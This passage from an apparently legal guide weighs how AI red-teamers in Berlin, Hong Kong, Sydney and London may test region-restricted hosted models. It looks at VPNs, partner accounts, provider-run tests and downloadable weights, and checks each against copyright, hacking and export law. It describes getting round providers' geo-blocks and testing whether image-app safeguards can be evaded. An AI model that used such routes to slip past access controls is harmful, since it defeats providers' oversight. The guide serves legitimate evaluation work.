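On this reasoning, being in Germany doesn't put the Berlin tester beyond the reach of Section 1201. The Canadian relay probably doesn't matter either, because it is only where her tool is located, although that location could matter in a separate claim against the VPN company for supplying the tool. The claim against her depends on where the provider checks her location. Many websites run such checks on servers close to the visitor, and a provider whose whole check ran in Frankfurt would have a weak claim under the section. *Cadence* suggests that the section could apply if the same sign-in system also consulted account records in California. She could still argue, with good support, that using a VPN isn't circumvention.

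Computer-access laws overlap similarly. A country can usually prosecute people who act from its territory, and often people abroad who break into computers within its borders. Germany and the United States could both claim jurisdiction over the Berlin tester, while Canada would have little reason to.

Enforcing a ruling is also harder than getting one. An American judgment against someone in Berlin or Hong Kong has no automatic effect there. An arbitrator's award is easier to enforce abroad, because most countries have agreed to recognise such awards under a 1958 treaty. Even so, few providers would pay to enforce one over a single tester's subscription.

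### Routes that need no evasion

**An approved account or address** gives a tester the most realistic view because she uses the service the provider actually runs, including its filters. But if the provider exempts her address from the location check, she can no longer test the check itself. The provider also knows which account is hers and could treat it differently from a customer's. To detect this, she can compare some of the answers she gets with those a colleague gets from an ordinary account in a supported country.

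She also needs to know which version of the model she is testing, because a result from one version may not apply to another. According to The Next Web, neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA received. Anthropic has separately released a restricted version with different safeguards.

An approved address doesn't override export controls. The US order of June 2026 applied by nationality, so an approved address would not have helped a foreign tester. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need nationality-based controls on users. According to DW, OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

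A red-teamer can design the prompts and analyse the answers while a colleague in a supported country runs the prompts on her own account. This works well for behaviour that doesn't depend on location, such as whether a jailbreak succeeds in Cantonese, but it can't show what people in the restricted country see.

Anthropic's commercial terms make this easier because customers own the model's answers and can normally share them. But the terms also apply the regional policy to a customer's own users, so the partner shouldn't give the tester live access. It is much safer for the partner to review a fixed set of prompts, run them and send back the results. Forwarding whatever the tester types would look a lot like running a transfer station. The terms don't specify exactly which arrangements are allowed, so it is worth asking the provider. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, a subsidiary of a Shanghai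 company can't act as the partner, even if it operates from Paris.

**A red-teamer can ask the provider to run her tests.** Because she never uses the model herself, she doesn't breach a rule about who may use it. The provider can also test a model before release, simulate a user in any country and inspect records that no outsider sees, so it can answer questions that the other routes can't. But she has to trust it to run every prompt and report every answer. She can rely less on that trust by fixing the prompts and scoring rules in advance, asking for complete logs, and having a partner repeat a random sample. Sanctions may still prevent the provider from working for her, and sending her an answer that contains controlled technology could need an export licence.

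Government institutes run joint testing exercises through an international network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China isn't a member. The institutes share languages and expertise that no single team has. In an exercise on ten languages, Japan and Australia independently repeated some tests on slightly different computing set-ups.

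Such exercises aren't designed to check a regional restriction. The ten-language test used only downloadable models, which have no location check once someone has a copy. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later exercise on AI agents, which included a closed-weight model and aimed mainly to improve testing methods. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the agents used simulated tools, which avoided real harm but made the test less realistic.

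Government access can also stop for political reasons. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Britain's institute wouldn't get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. It reversed that request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. Two days later, Britain and Canada announced that they would explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). An independent researcher needs an institute's invitation to join such work.

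**Downloadable models.** A tester who runs a model on her own computer needs no account and can repeat a test as often as she likes. She can also change the model's instructions or examine its weights, which a hosted service doesn't permit. But she learns nothing about a provider's filters or geo-blocks. Tests through an API, by contrast, can't isolate the model from what the provider adds. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit of seven American and Chinese models, warns that providers may add instructions and filters that users can't see, so its conclusions describe the services people use rather than the weights alone.

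A licence can restrict a model by region even when no technical barrier does. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family grants no rights to people domiciled in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. A Berlin academic who downloaded one would have no licence to run it, whether or not she used a VPN. A tester should therefore read the licence before testing, and also check that no sanctions rule applies to her or her employer.

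### Four worked cases

The cases assume that nobody involved is on a sanctions list or in an embargoed country, and that no provider has banned the tester personally.

- **Sydney:** A contractor tests a hosted model that the provider doesn't offer in Australia. The provider owns the software, controls the servers and has agreed in writing that she may connect from Sydney.
- **Berlin:** An academic uses a VPN to open an account for a hosted model that the provider withholds from the whole EU. She pays for it herself and hasn't asked the provider.
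- **Hong Kong:** An evaluator at a local charity uses a VPN to reach Google's Gemini API, which Google doesn't offer there. She hasn't asked Google.
- **Deployer:** A London company has built an image app on another firm's model and has switched off one feature for British users. It asks an employee to check that the block works.

In the table, "settled" means a statute or contract gives a clear answer, "arguable" means a court could decide either way, and "unknown" means there is too little authority to predict the result.

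| Legal layer | Sydney | Berlin | Hong Kong | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 | No violation: settled | Probably no violation: arguable | Probably no violation: arguable | No violation: settled |
| Local copyright law | No violation: settled | Probably no violation: arguable | Unknown | No violation: settled |
| Computer-access law | Authorised: settled | Probably no offence: arguable | Arguable under US law, unknown under local law | Authorised: settled |
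| Provider's terms | No breach: settled | Breach: settled | Breach: settled | Probably no breach: arguable |
| Export controls | Probably no licence needed: arguable | Probably no licence needed: arguable | Probably no licence needed: arguable | Probably no licence needed: arguable |

The last row is the same in every case because it is still undecided whether prompting a hosted model is an export, though the Commerce Department's usual view favours the testers.

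**The contractor in Sydney** has the permission that copyright and computer-access law require. She should keep the document after the project ends, in case she has to prove that permission in an Australian court. The document protects her only within its terms, so if she tested a second model that it didn't cover, or let a colleague in Shanghai use her account, she would be in much the same position as the Berlin academic.

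**The academic in Berlin** clearly breaches the provider's terms, and EU geo-blocking rules don't help her because the provider treats all member states alike. The copyright claims against her are weak, since she receives answers and not the provider's software. Computer-access law is a greater concern. Germany's main hacking offence, section 202a of its Criminal Code, covers getting unauthorised access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection. A prosecutor could argue that a VPN overcomes a geo-block, and she could reply that it only gives the provider's system misleading information. Her academic motives wouldn't settle that argument. A partner in the United States could run most of her tests without raising the question.

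**The evaluator in Hong Kong** faces the most uncertainty. Hong Kong's Copyright Ordinance lets copyright owners sue people who circumvent technological measures, and its Telecommunications Ordinance makes it an offence to knowingly get unauthorised access to a program or data in a computer by telecommunications. No known decision applies either law to a provider's regional restriction. Before using a VPN, she should try to get the same API through Vertex AI. If she can open an account there in her own name, she would not need to get around the restriction. Before testing Claude, she would also need to know who controls her employer. If a mainland company does, Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude her even on a business trip to London.

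**The deployer's tester** has her employer's consent to bypass its own block. She can first try the feature from London, where the app should block it, and ask a colleague in Dublin to confirm that it works there. She can then try again from London through a VPN to see how easily customers could evade the block. Her employer doesn't need the provider's permission for this, because the provider didn't install the block. If the provider had installed it, her employer's consent wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's business terms, for example, forbid customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" in its services.

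A red-teamer's choice of test material may be legally riskier than her use of a VPN. If the blocked feature makes sexual images of real people, she could commit an offence by producing one to prove that the block has failed, and no company can authorise that. A block like Grok's also covers images of people in bikinis, so she could test it with a photograph of an adult colleague who has agreed to be shown in a bikini.
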